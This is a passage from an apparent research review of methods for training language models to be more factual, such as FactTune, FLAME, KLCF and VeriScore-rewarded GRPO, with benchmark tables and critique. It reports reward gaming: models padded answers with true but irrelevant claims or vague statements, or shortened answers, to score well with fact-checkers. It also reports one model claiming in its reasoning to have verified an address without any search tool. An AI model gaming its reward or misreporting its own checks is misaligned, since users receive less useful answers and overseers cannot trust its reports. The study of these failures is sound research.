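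That gain of 3.7 points is only a fifth of the gain Tian and colleagues found. Part of the difference may be because they picked well-known people, while the later test set includes obscure ones, such as the actress Marianne McAndrew, about whom a small model may have learned little.

Lin and colleagues then tried training data that looked better. The same base model's biographies scored 55.4% when it had documents to consult, compared with 39.1% when it didn't. They used the biographies written with documents as the preferred answers and those written without them as the dispreferred ones. These labels should have been right most of the time, but DPO lowered the score from 35.7% to 23.5% and raised the number of false claims per biography from 23.7 to 34.9.

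Their explanation is that the preferred biographies contained facts the model had never learned. It could not pick up thousands of separate facts from a few hundred examples about other people, but it could learn to write that sort of detail, so it invented details. Labels therefore need to be accurate, and the preferred answer also has to be one the model could have written from its own knowledge. This is why ranking a model's own answers works better than showing it superior answers from another source.

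### FLAME and general instructions

The full method, FLAME, used Llama-2-70B and changed both stages of training. It started with 3,200 instructions and answers written by people. A model fine-tuned on these data sorted the instructions into those that needed a factual answer, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and those that didn't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For each factual instruction, Lin and colleagues replaced the human answer with ten answers from the base model, so that supervised fine-tuning would not introduce unfamiliar facts. They kept the human answers for the rest.

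For DPO, Lin and colleagues added about 20,000 instructions, and the fine-tuned model wrote four answers to each. The same model scored the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5, which produced helpfulness pairs for all kinds of instructions. Only the factual instructions also had a factuality pair, consisting of the answers with the highest and lowest factual precision. Lin and colleagues dropped this pair if the two answers' helpfulness scores differed by more than 0.5, so that training for factuality would not also reward an unhelpful answer. In the version built on ordinary fine-tuning, this left 3,315 factuality pairs.

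The win rates below are against the standard method, with GPT-4 as the judge. The other columns give the percentage of claims that FActScore rated as supported for 183 biographies, 241 factual instructions from the AlpacaEval test set ("Alpaca Fact") and 141 prompts from FAVA.

| Training | Win rate | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers, no DPO | 27.1% | 44.7 | 38.6 | 54.4 |
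| Human answers, helpfulness pairs (standard) | 50.0% | 42.3 | 41.6 | 52.9 |
| Human answers, factuality pairs | 40.8% | 47.1 | 48.2 | 57.9 |
| Human answers, both kinds of pairs | 51.7% | 44.9 | 45.0 | 56.4 |
| FLAME's fine-tuning, helpfulness pairs | 50.4% | 46.3 | 43.9 | 55.0 |
| FLAME's fine-tuning, both kinds of pairs | 51.2% | 47.9 | 48.7 | 58.9 |

FLAME beat the standard method by 5.6 points on biographies, with no loss in win rate. Most of that gain, 4.0 points, came from changing the fine-tuning data, which needs no fact-checking. The detector contributed the other 1.6 points, through the added factuality pairs. The pairs contributed more on the other two test sets, with 4.8 of 7.1 points on Alpaca Fact and 3.9 of 6.0 on FAVA.

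On biographies, FLAME also limited the loss of factuality from fine-tuning but did not improve on the base model. The base model, given five examples to imitate, scored 53.1, higher than any fine-tuned version, although its biographies contained only about half as many claims as FLAME's. Training for helpfulness encourages long, detailed answers, which contain more errors.

Factuality pairs alone gave a win rate of 40.8%, which Lin and colleagues treat as a sign that methods like FactTune sacrifice helpfulness. The loss is relative to the standard method, since the model without DPO had a win rate of only 27.1%. Length is probably part of the reason, because helpfulness pairs made biographies 22% longer, while factuality pairs made them about 5% shorter. Chen and colleagues, who compare DPO with online training, point out that removing false statements shortens an answer. Preferred answers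 therefore tend to be shorter, and DPO can learn to write shorter answers rather than more accurate ones.

Two variations show how much the labelling details matter. When Lin and colleagues made factuality pairs for every instruction instead of only the factual ones, the biography score rose from 45.0 to 46.8, but the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%. In another version, a classifier first picked out the sentences that needed checking, so that phrases such as "Of course" would not affect the score. The biography score fell to 42.9, close to the 42.3 of a model trained without factuality pairs. Lin and colleagues blame errors by the classifier. If they are right, a modest amount of extra noise in the detector removed nearly all the benefit.

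*Stick to What You Know* (2026) observes that the model's own answers, which FLAME relies on, may contain false claims, and that fine-tuning on them may reinforce hallucination. Using the model's answers also discards any facts in the human answer that the model knew but didn't mention. A preferred answer in DPO can contain false claims too, like the wrong year of death in the Wollstonecraft biography. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by labelling each sentence, so that the model learns only from the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the dispreferred one. However, the training then depends on the detector being right about individual sentences.

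### An independent attempt to reproduce FLAME

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained FLAME and its comparison models at the original size of 70 billion parameters. The first three rows of the table give the difference in FActScore points between FLAME and the standard method.

| Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | +5.6 | +2.6 |
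| Alpaca Fact | +7.1 | +2.5 |
| FAVA | +6.0 | −0.6 |
| Win rate against the standard method | 51.2% | 37.7% |

Amatya and colleagues reproduced the factuality gain on two of the three test sets, but at less than half its published size. Their results did not support the claim that the gain comes without a loss of helpfulness, and correcting the win rate for answer length raised it only to 38.6%. Because Lin and colleagues had not released their code or the models that scored helpfulness and factuality, Amatya and colleagues had to substitute their own and use a newer GPT-4 judge. They trained each model once, so they can't say which difference caused the lower win rate.

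They also applied FLAME's training to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, and graded the result with VeriScore. Factual precision went from 35.1% to 33.8% on biographies and from 61.8% to 62.1% on Alpaca Fact, and neither change was statistically significant. However, the test put FLAME at a disadvantage, because the researchers trained only a small LoRA update and, to save work, reused fine-tuning answers from Llama-2-70B. The smaller model was therefore learning from another model's knowledge, which FLAME was designed to avoid.

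Amatya and colleagues did not retrain FactTune, but one of their checks is relevant to its labels. They verified the biography claims from all their models a second time, using only the subject's Wikipedia article as evidence. Passages from the article supported just two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. FLAME moved from slightly below the untrained model to slightly above it, but the difference was still not significant. Articles about the famous people in FactTune's training set are probably more complete. For less famous people, a detector limited to one article would reject many true claims, and a model trained on its labels would partly learn which facts Wikipedia tends to include.

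## Training on the model's own confidence

A detector that checks claims against Wikipedia is of little use on subjects without a good article. Tian and colleagues therefore also trained models on their other score, which needs no outside text because it measures the share of a model's sampled answers that agree. They call this method FactTune-MC, for "model confidence".

GPT-3.5 extracts the claims and writes a question for each, and Llama-1-7B supplies the 20 answers to each question. A string comparison groups answers that contain the same words, ignoring words such as "the". The questions have to be specific. If half the answers to "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" were "cello" and half "basketball", the claim that he plays the cello would get a low score even if the model never named a wrong instrument. A response's score is the average of its claims' scores. As in FactTune-FS, the higher-scoring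 response in each pair becomes the preferred one for DPO.

### A confident error

Suppose a model answers three questions about Mary Wollstonecraft 20 times each:

| Question | Commonest answer | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was she born? | London (19 of 20) | 0.95 | yes |
| In what year did she die? | 1798 (18 of 20) | 0.90 | no, 1797 |
| Whom did she marry? | William Godwin (12 of 20) | 0.60 | yes |

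The birthplace correctly gets a high score. But a biography that says she was born in London and died in 1798 scores $(0.95+0.90)/2=0.925$, while one that says she was born in London and married Godwin scores $(0.95+0.60)/2=0.775$. The biography with the wrong date becomes the preferred answer, and DPO makes that date more likely.

The score also doesn't depend on which date the biography gives. As Tian and colleagues describe the method, it measures how often the model gives its most common answer, whether or not that answer matches the claim. A biography with the correct year, 1797, would lead to the same question and also score 0.90. Training on these labels therefore can't teach the model to prefer the right date, and mainly teaches it to write about things it answers consistently.

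### What FactTune-MC gained

The table gives the average number of claims per answer before and after DPO, with FActScore as the grader. The last column shows the accuracy that FactTune-FS reached with labels from Wikipedia.

| Model and task | True claims | False claims | Share true | FactTune-FS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.78 → 10.59 | 12.16 → 2.94 | 56.8% → 78.3% | 81.2% |
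| Llama-2, biographies | 12.19 → 11.31 | 5.19 → 2.06 | 70.1% → 84.6% | 89.5% |
| Llama-1, medical answers | 10.75 → 12.31 | 6.31 → 6.88 | 63.0% → 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Llama-2, medical answers | 11.75 → 11.41 | 6.75 → 4.80 | 63.5% → 70.4% | 78.3% |

Training on confidence labels produced most of the gain on biographies, but the models improved by making fewer claims. Llama-2 made 60% fewer false claims and 7% fewer true ones, and Llama-1 made 23% fewer true claims. On medical answers, Llama-1 made more false claims after training, and its accuracy rose slightly only because its true claims increased by a larger percentage.

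FActScore was not used to label these pairs, so its scores are better evidence here than for FactTune-FS, where the same kind of detector both labelled the pairs and scored the results. However, Tian and colleagues' human raters checked only FactTune-FS. Also, the confidence scores came from Llama-1 in every experiment, so Llama-2 was trained on an older model's confidence rather than its own.

Tian and colleagues also tried having GPT-3.5 group answers by meaning instead of using string matching, with 12 samples per question. This led to biographies that were 79.4% correct, compared with 84.0% for string matching. On medical answers the gap was half a point, 66.8% against 67.3%.

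They suspect that string matching misjudges the model's uncertainty in the same direction on every claim, while GPT-3.5 errs in both directions and so produces noisier pairs. They did not test this, but it makes mathematical sense, because a constant error added to both answers' scores cancels when the scores are compared. However, the bias would have to be about equally large for every claim, and with only 59 people in the test set, part of the gap could be chance.

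### Why unfamiliar facts do harm

Labels based on confidence may have an advantage apart from their accuracy, because they favour facts the model already knows. When Lin and colleagues trained a model to prefer biographies written with access to documents, it invented more details. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this effect in a more controlled experiment, using short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" and PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model.

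Gekhman and colleagues first estimated which facts the model knew. For each question, they used ten different prompts and collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers to each, or 170 answers per question. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. All the training answers were correct, and no test question appeared in training.

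The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all and was worse at answering other questions. Across all the runs, a simple formula fitted test accuracy well:

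$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training facts are unknown, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about 4 points. Measured accuracy for that mixture fell from 43.0% with early stopping to 38.8% with full training. Accuracy also fell on questions of a different type from those in the training set, though by less.

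Most of the drop in accuracy was on facts the model used to know. After full training on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered 55.8% of the questions it had originally answered correctly under every prompt, compared with 95.6% at the early stopping point.

However, training on facts for which the model's most likely answer was only sometimes correct gave higher overall accuracy (43.6%) than training on facts for which it was always correct (40.5%). A filter that keeps only the most confident claims could therefore discard useful examples.

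Other work supports Lin and colleagues' explanation that the model picks up a habit of writing details it hasn't learned. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers attached to unfamiliar training examples. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites Sun and colleagues' related finding that after a model learns a name as a new answer, that name becomes more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

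Unfamiliar examples can also be useful for teaching a model when not to answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model, and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and further training did not lower that accuracy. They tested only one model and only short answers, so it is unclear whether familiar but partly false text could be better training material for long answers.

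### Wikipedia text or the model's own

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tests this directly. The researchers fine-tuned three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each (Mistral, Gemma and Llama-2) to write biographies, plot summaries of books and films, and explanations of medical terms. The training texts came either from Wikipedia ("gold" data) or from the model itself, which wrote ten about each subject.

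A language model split every text into claims, a filter removed some of them, and another language model merged the rest into a paragraph. When no claims survived, the model learned to refuse. The researchers compared these filters:

- MiniCheck, an entailment checker, kept claims that the Wikipedia text supported. Gold texts skipped this step because all their claims count as supported.
- A probe kept claims that it classified as supported from the model's activations, without seeing the Wikipedia text.
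- A random filter kept claims regardless of their truth.

Shorter texts tend to contain fewer errors, so the researchers trimmed the texts about each subject to the same number of claims, whatever the source or filter. They then tested each model on 932 people, 301 titles and 100 medical terms that were not in the training data, and used MiniCheck to check the results against Wikipedia. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of supported claims for Mistral, Gemma and Llama-2, in that order.

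| Training data | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 / 25.5 / 31.6 | 13.6 / 28.7 / 47.4 | 34.6 / 43.6 / 33.2 |
| Gold | 54.9 / 36.2 / 32.9 | 34.4 / 21.4 / 25.8 | 56.8 / 44.1 / 48.9 |
| Gold, probe filter | 66.9 / 42.6 / – | 64.8 / 36.9 / 37.3 | 64.1 / 54.8 / 54.7 |
| Model's own, random filter | 53.4 / 43.3 / 42.2 | 52.1 / 34.5 / 50.5 | 41.1 / 47.9 / 41.2 |
| Model's own, MiniCheck filter | 69.5 / 57.8 / 60.5 | 67.5 / 50.9 / 59.1 | 60.9 / 54.6 / 57.9 |
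| Model's own, probe filter | 76.6 / 62.1 / 65.9 | 70.9 / 52.3 / 59.2 | 68.8 / 60.7 / 65.1 |

With the MiniCheck filter, training on the model's own text beat training on gold text in all nine comparisons, by 4 to 33 points. Training on gold text made Gemma and Llama-2 worse on plots than they were before fine-tuning.

The probe filter beat the MiniCheck filter by up to 8 points, and by about 5 on average. This is surprising because the probe selected less accurate data. Wikipedia supported only 64% to 86% of the claims in that data, compared with 100% (by MiniCheck's own verdict) for the data MiniCheck selected. The external detector was still useful, since the MiniCheck filter beat the random one by about 15 points on average. The choice between MiniCheck and the probe therefore mattered much less than using one of them.

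Two further results fit the idea that training on unfamiliar facts makes a model less factual. Filtering the gold text with the probe raised factuality by 6 to 30 points, even though every claim it removed was in Wikipedia. (The entry for Llama-2 on biographies is missing because the probe rejected all the gold claims.) The probe's advantage over MiniCheck was also generally largest for subjects that appear rarely in a public collection of training text, except in medicine.

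Gold data had its most striking effect on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. Training on the gold (correct) answers lowered Mistral's accuracy from 68.3% to 44.2% and Llama-2's from 60.2% to 39.8%. Training the models on their own answers, filtered by MiniCheck, raised accuracy to 72.9% and 65.8%, partly because the models declined 19% and 54% of the questions. The probe filter did slightly worse than MiniCheck here, so accurate labels may matter more when an answer is a single fact.

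### How far the probe measures belief

The researchers trained the probe on MiniCheck's labels for a separate set of subjects. They call the probe's verdicts the model's "beliefs", but the probe is partly a copy of that external detector, limited to what it can predict from the model's activations. This limit could help if it removes some of MiniCheck's random mistakes, but the experiments don't test this.

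MiniCheck also graded every model, and nobody checked the trained models' claims by hand. MiniCheck was right on 83% of about 3,000 claims that people had labelled for Min and colleagues. Using it as both labeller and grader may have inflated the measured gains. This is less likely to explain why training with the probe beat training with MiniCheck, since a model trained directly on claims that MiniCheck passes should benefit at least as much from MiniCheck's mistakes.

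More seriously, the probe favored vaguer claims. For example, only the probe accepted that the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer "published books", while only MiniCheck accepted that he became a professor at the University of Halle. Trimming the texts to an equal number of claims does not control for this, because a vague claim counts as much as a precise one.

The trained models wrote less informative text. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to 10.5 with the probe filter, and the model refused 29% of the time. The number of supported claims in a typical biography fell from roughly 19 to 8. Two annotators rated 100 of these biographies for detail, ignoring accuracy, and gave only 37% the top rating. One biography says only that Gregor Wentzel "was born and is known for his work".

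Some of the improvement carried over to other subjects. Training Mistral on biographies it had written, filtered with the probe, raised its factuality on plot summaries from 13.6% to 59.7%, compared with 70.9% after training on plot summaries. Llama-2 gained less, and training it on medical terms left its plot summaries about as accurate as before.

### Checking the claims before rewarding them

The Wollstonecraft example shows the weakness of training on confidence alone, and the Wikipedia texts show that training on true claims can be harmful if the model doesn't know them. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a method called KLCF, which rewards claims that the base model makes by itself and that an outside check has confirmed.

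The base model answers each question eight times. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, checks the claims in these answers against Wikipedia. Li and colleagues remove duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims, leaving a checklist of about 11 facts per question. They also fine-tune a copy of the base model on the supported and refuted claims to judge single claims without documents. They leave out inconclusive claims, about 17% of the total for the 14-billion-parameter model, so that this judge does not learn to treat every unconfirmed claim as false.

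During GRPO training, the main part of the reward is

$$R=\tfrac14 R_{\text{recall}}+\tfrac14 R_{\text{precision}}+\tfrac12 R_{\text{truth}}.$$

$R_{\text{recall}}$ is the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly. $R_{\text{precision}}$ is the same share, but counts only the facts that the answer mentions, and $R_{\text{truth}}$ is the judge's average score for all the answer's claims. Smaller terms reward readable text and penalise bad formatting and excessive length.

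Suppose the checklist for Wollstonecraft has five facts, including her death in 1797. An answer that states three of them correctly, gives 1798 as the year of death and omits the fifth has $R_{\text{recall}}=3/5$ and $R_{\text{precision}}=3/4$. If the judge's average score is 0.8, the reward is $0.15+0.19+0.40=0.74$. The wrong date lowers the reward no matter how often the model repeats it, as long as the correct date is on the checklist. The correct date can be there only if the base model gave it in at least one of its eight answers.

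Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with this reward and with several alternatives. The table gives FActScore results on biographies, precision and recall on LongFact (a set of prompts for long factual answers), and recall on LongWiki, whose prompts come from Wikipedia pages. For the win rate, GPT-4.1 compared each trained model's LongFact answers with the untrained model's.

| Reward | FActScore | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongWiki recall | Win rate |
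|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.8% | 68.5% | 61.4% | 66.1% | – |
| FActScore | 54.8% | 69.0% | 63.4% | 53.2% | 54.7% |
| Model's own true/false judgement | 52.0% | 71.8% | 23.2% | 49.8% | 8.6% |
| KLCF, checklist only | 48.8% | 67.2% | 72.9% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| KLCF, judge only | 69.6% | 79.3% | 63.3% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| KLCF, both | 61.2% | 70.4% | 77.6% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

The model's own judgement, the reward closest to pure confidence, raised precision but removed most of the content from the LongFact answers. The KLCF judge alone gave the highest precision, but the LongWiki answers also lost much of their detail. The checklist counteracted this loss, and the judge and checklist together improved both precision and recall. The method also worked on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, but most of the gain was in recall: FActScore rose from 61.1%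 to 65.0%, while LongFact recall rose from 41.2% to 68.6%.

Rewarding coverage probably explains much of KLCF's advantage over a plain FActScore reward. In a separate comparison that started from a fine-tuned model, Li and colleagues added the number of claims to the FActScore reward. The resulting model reached 75.7% precision and 65.2% recall on LongFact, not far below KLCF's 78.3% and 66.8%. KLCF retrieves no documents during training, so computing its rewards took 127 seconds per training step, against 1,056 for FActScore. KLCF first needs about 20 hours of preparation, which later runs can reuse.

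These results need an independent check, because Qwen2.5-72B both labelled the training claims and graded the factuality of the trained models. The win rates come from a different model, GPT-4.1, but it compared answers for comprehensiveness as well as factuality, and the trained model's responses grew from about 100 to 700 tokens during training. Li and colleagues report no human ratings.

The judge used in the reward also makes mistakes. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it was right 83.5% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims. Because it has the same underlying knowledge as the model it scores, it may accept some of that model's misconceptions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring training to the base model's knowledge could reinforce its mistakes, and they rely on the Wikipedia labels to limit this. Kang and colleagues found that a reward model's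 hallucinations can seriously weaken reinforcement learning for factuality. They obtained better biographies and plot summaries by controlling how the reward model responds to unfamiliar claims.

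## A web-search fact-checker as the reward in reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues prepared a checklist of facts for each question before training, so that training required no searches. Chen and colleagues instead run the checker during training. It extracts the claims from every answer the model writes, searches Google and gives a verdict on each claim, and the model's next update depends on those verdicts. This lets the checker judge claims that nobody anticipated, but it also pushes the model towards whatever the checker accepts, even when the checker is wrong.

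Chen and colleagues wanted to train a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. On their six benchmarks of long factual answers, existing reasoning models had lower average factual precision than their non-reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B scored 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen-2.5-32B. Chen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning for reasoning models concentrates on mathematics and code and neglects factuality.

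### Fitting the checker into the loop

Chen and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first tried to pick fact-seeking questions out of real chatbot conversations, but a language model sorted them unreliably, so they had Llama 4 write 7,000 new questions, such as why some materials conduct electricity better than others. They used 3,000 of these for supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to reason before answering. They used the other 4,000 for GRPO, in which the model wrote four answers to each question, so the checker had to judge about 16,000 answers.

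The original VeriScore processes an answer one sentence at a time, so it takes two minutes. The faster version sends all the sentences to the claim extractor at once, runs the searches in parallel, and then verifies the claims in parallel. This took 32 GPUs running copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to extract and verify the claims, while the model in training used 40.

### The reward

An answer that doesn't follow the required format gets −1. Any other answer $y$ gets

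$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbf{1}[\,y\succ y_{\text{base}}\,],$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the number of all claims. The last term adds $\mu$ if a judge prefers the answer to the base model's and nothing otherwise. The judge is the base model itself, which writes its own answer to the question and then decides which of the two is better.

The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. The extra 1 also lowers the score of very short answers in particular. "Mary Wollstonecraft was a writer" has a precision of 1/1 but scores 0.5, while 10 true claims out of 10 score 0.91 and 50 out of 50 score 0.98. The second term rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each further true claim worth less than the one before.

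The weight $\lambda$ determines how many errors the model can trade for detail. With $\mu=0$, a short answer without errors and a long one with ten errors compare as follows:

| Answer | $F/(T+1)$ | $\log(1+F)$ | Reward, $\lambda=0.01$ | Reward, $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 true claims out of 10 | 0.909 | 2.398 | 0.933 | 1.149 |
| 40 true claims out of 50 | 0.784 | 3.714 | 0.821 | 1.156 |

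The short answer scores much higher at $\lambda=0.01$, but the long answer scores slightly higher at $\lambda=0.1$, despite its ten false claims. The order changes at a $\lambda$ of about 0.095.

The same formula shows when adding one more claim raises the expected reward. For the answer with 40 true claims out of 50 and $\lambda=0$, the claim's chance of passing the checker must be above 78%. At $\lambda=0.1$ the threshold falls to about 70%, so the model gains by including more doubtful claims. An obscure claim may have a low chance of passing even if it is true.

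GRPO then compares the rewards for the four answers to each question. Chen and colleagues use a version that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the update is small when the four rewards are nearly equal.

### True claims about the wrong subject

In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. Wildes was the lawyer who defended John Lennon against deportation. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. A reward based only on factual precision and amount of detail would rate this answer highly, although it hardly addresses the question.

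To see how common this is, they trained models with different combinations of the three terms. The figures are averages over the six benchmarks, and the win rates are based on GPT-4o's comparisons of each model's responses with the base model's.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
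| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone cut unsupported claims by more than half and increased supported ones. The total number of claims in this run fell only from about 46 to 40, although Chen and colleagues warn that this kind of reward leads to much shorter answers. The extra 1 in the denominator may have limited the drop. But the win rate fell to 43.5%, which suggests that some of the new facts had little to do with the question.

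Adding the detail term raised both precision and detail. The resulting model had the highest factual precision in the table, but GPT-4o preferred its answers least. When Chen and colleagues read the answers, they found more general statements that were true but less relevant. Adding the relevance term to this reward lowered precision from 74.5% to 67.1% and removed 5.5 supported claims per answer, so padding probably accounts for a good part of the 74.5%.

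Rewarding precision and relevance without the detail term raised the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points compared with rewarding precision alone. Chen and colleagues treat this as their main model, but consider the mixture with $\lambda=0.01$ and $\mu=0.1$ a reasonable choice for people who prefer fuller answers. At $\lambda=0.1$, the model made 88% more supported claims than the base model, but unsupported claims also increased and the win rate fell below 50% again.

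The relevance term is a weak safeguard in any single comparison. Suppose one answer about Leon Wildes contains 30 true claims about immigration law, and another contains 12 claims about Wildes himself, 8 of them true. The first term gives the irrelevant answer 30/31, or 0.97. The relevant answer gets 8/13, or 0.62, which rises to 0.72 if the judge prefers it and adds the 0.1 bonus. The bonus can change the order only when the other terms differ by less than 0.1. Since it worked on average, most competing answers were probably closer than that, and the bonus may have kept the model from developing a habit of giving irrelevant answers.

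### DPO against online training

Chen and colleagues also trained a model with DPO, using VeriScore to choose the preference pairs. Both models started from the same kind of supervised fine-tuning. This fine-tuning alone raised precision to 55.9% but reduced supported claims to 17.5 per answer. Two of the benchmarks are deliberately hard. Factory-Hard consists of questions that people verified, and FactBench-Hard contains real user questions on which earlier models often hallucinated.

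| Benchmark | Base precision | DPO precision | GRPO precision | DPO win rate | GRPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% | 79.7% | 79.4% | 47.2% | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% | 70.5% | 70.3% | 33.7% | 51.3% |
| Alpaca Fact | 60.2% | 79.2% | 79.7% | 32.5% | 50.4% |
| Biographies | 25.9% | 46.6% | 47.1% | 48.3% | 59.8% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% | 50.9% | 54.8% | 30.1% | 47.1% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% | 79.7% | 77.1% | 35.0% | 52.8% |
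| **Average** | **45.0%** | **67.8%** | **68.1%** | **37.8%** | **54.4%** |

DPO almost matched online training on precision. Its answers contained fewer supported claims (25.7 against 29.0), and GPT-4o preferred those answers to the base model's only 37.8% of the time. Online training had a win rate below 50% only on Factory-Hard, where precision more than doubled.

This comparison changes both the training method and the reward, because the DPO pairs reflect only precision while the GRPO reward also includes relevance. The GRPO model trained on precision alone is a fairer match for DPO. Its precision was 1.9 points higher than the DPO model's, its win rate was 5.7 points higher, and it made 4.3 more supported claims. Adding relevance to the reward raised the win rate by another 10.9 points, so about two thirds of the win-rate advantage comes from the relevance term and one third from training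 online. A DPO model trained on pairs that also require relevance might close much of the gap. Lin and colleagues tried something similar by combining factuality pairs with helpfulness pairs.

### A second test of the same reward

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used VeriScore as the reward for two other models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. The training questions came from real conversations, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model checked the claims against web pages downloaded beforehand. Their description of the reward doesn't include a relevance term.

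They compared it with DPO and with two other rewards. One was a general quality score from a judge model. The other was 1 if the verifier read the whole answer and found no contradiction with the retrieved pages, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers and its score on AlpacaEval, a length-corrected win rate on varied instructions.

| Training | False claims | AlpacaEval |
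|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| GRPO, general quality judge | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing | 37.5% | 53.9 |

Training with the VeriScore reward again greatly improved factuality but greatly reduced quality. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model had learned to add correct but irrelevant information and to replace informative details with high-level statements that are trivially true. Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score fell less, from 41.7 to 38.4.

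DPO looks better here than in the experiment with Llama, although the researchers chose pairs by the same rules. It removed far fewer false claims than online training but lowered the AlpacaEval score by only 1.7 points. DPO therefore does not always lead to a win rate as poor as the Llama model's. One possible reason for the difference is that DPO changed the Qwen model less.

A judge of general quality can't replace the fact-checker. Training on the judge's score alone slightly increased the share of false claims. In one example, correcting the factual error in an answer raised the score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. This explains why a relevance term needs a small weight and why adding it lowers precision somewhat.

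The all-or-nothing reward kept AlpacaEval scores almost unchanged without any relevance term, probably because padding an answer doesn't raise this reward. If an answer has 8 true claims out of 10, adding 10 true but irrelevant ones raises its precision from 0.8 to 0.9, but its all-or-nothing score stays at 0 until the two errors are gone. Rewarding the share of claims that the pages did not contradict brought back the irrelevant facts, which fits this explanation. But very short answers also avoid contradictions, and with a weak KL penalty the model learned to write them. The next section covers rewards that deal with omissions and refusals directly.

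### Different graders, the same method

Chen and colleagues evaluated their model with a different checker from the one used in training. During training, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct extracted and verified the claims. For the final scores, they used the original VeriScore, which has its own fine-tuned extractor and verifier. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged relevance in training, and GPT-4o judged it in the evaluation. If the model had only learned phrases that fool Llama-3.3-70B, its scores under the other models should have risen much less.

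Separating the two versions of VeriScore doesn't remove errors that come from the method they share. Both count a claim as unsupported if a search doesn't confirm it, so a model that moves from obscure facts to well-documented ones scores better under both, even if the obscure facts were true. Tests by Valjakka and colleagues showed that different judges applying the same criterion tend to make the same errors.

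Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no person checked the trained model's answers, and they give cost as the reason. At the $4 per response that Min and colleagues paid, checking 100 answers would have cost $400, which is not much for a project that trained on 72 high-end GPUs.

The paper's one full example, an answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York, shows both the improvement and the need for a human check. The base model invented details freely, listing the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist at the hospital and describing a riot that killed 13 patients and several staff members. The trained model dropped most of these details. It gave a few specific facts of its own, such as the hospital's founding as an almshouse in 1736 (the base model had given 1738). It surrounded them with safe remarks, such as that the address makes the hospital easy to reach.

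Chen and colleagues say the trained model recovered a detail that the base model had left out, that insulin coma therapy was first used at Bellevue. But the psychiatrist Manfred Sakel had used the treatment in Europe before doctors at Bellevue adopted it. The trained model's wording is vaguer and describes the hospital only as contributing to the therapy's development. A search could easily seem to support that claim, because Bellevue and the therapy appear together in the history of psychiatry.

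### Checking the reasoning steps

VeriScore checks only the final answer in this set-up, not the reasoning before it. Before the Bellevue answer, for instance, the model writes that it has already verified the hospital's address, although it has no search tool. Chen and colleagues used another model to classify the reasoning and found many strategies such as summarising, explaining and comparing. Strategies common in mathematical reasoning, such as self-verification and backtracking, were less common here.

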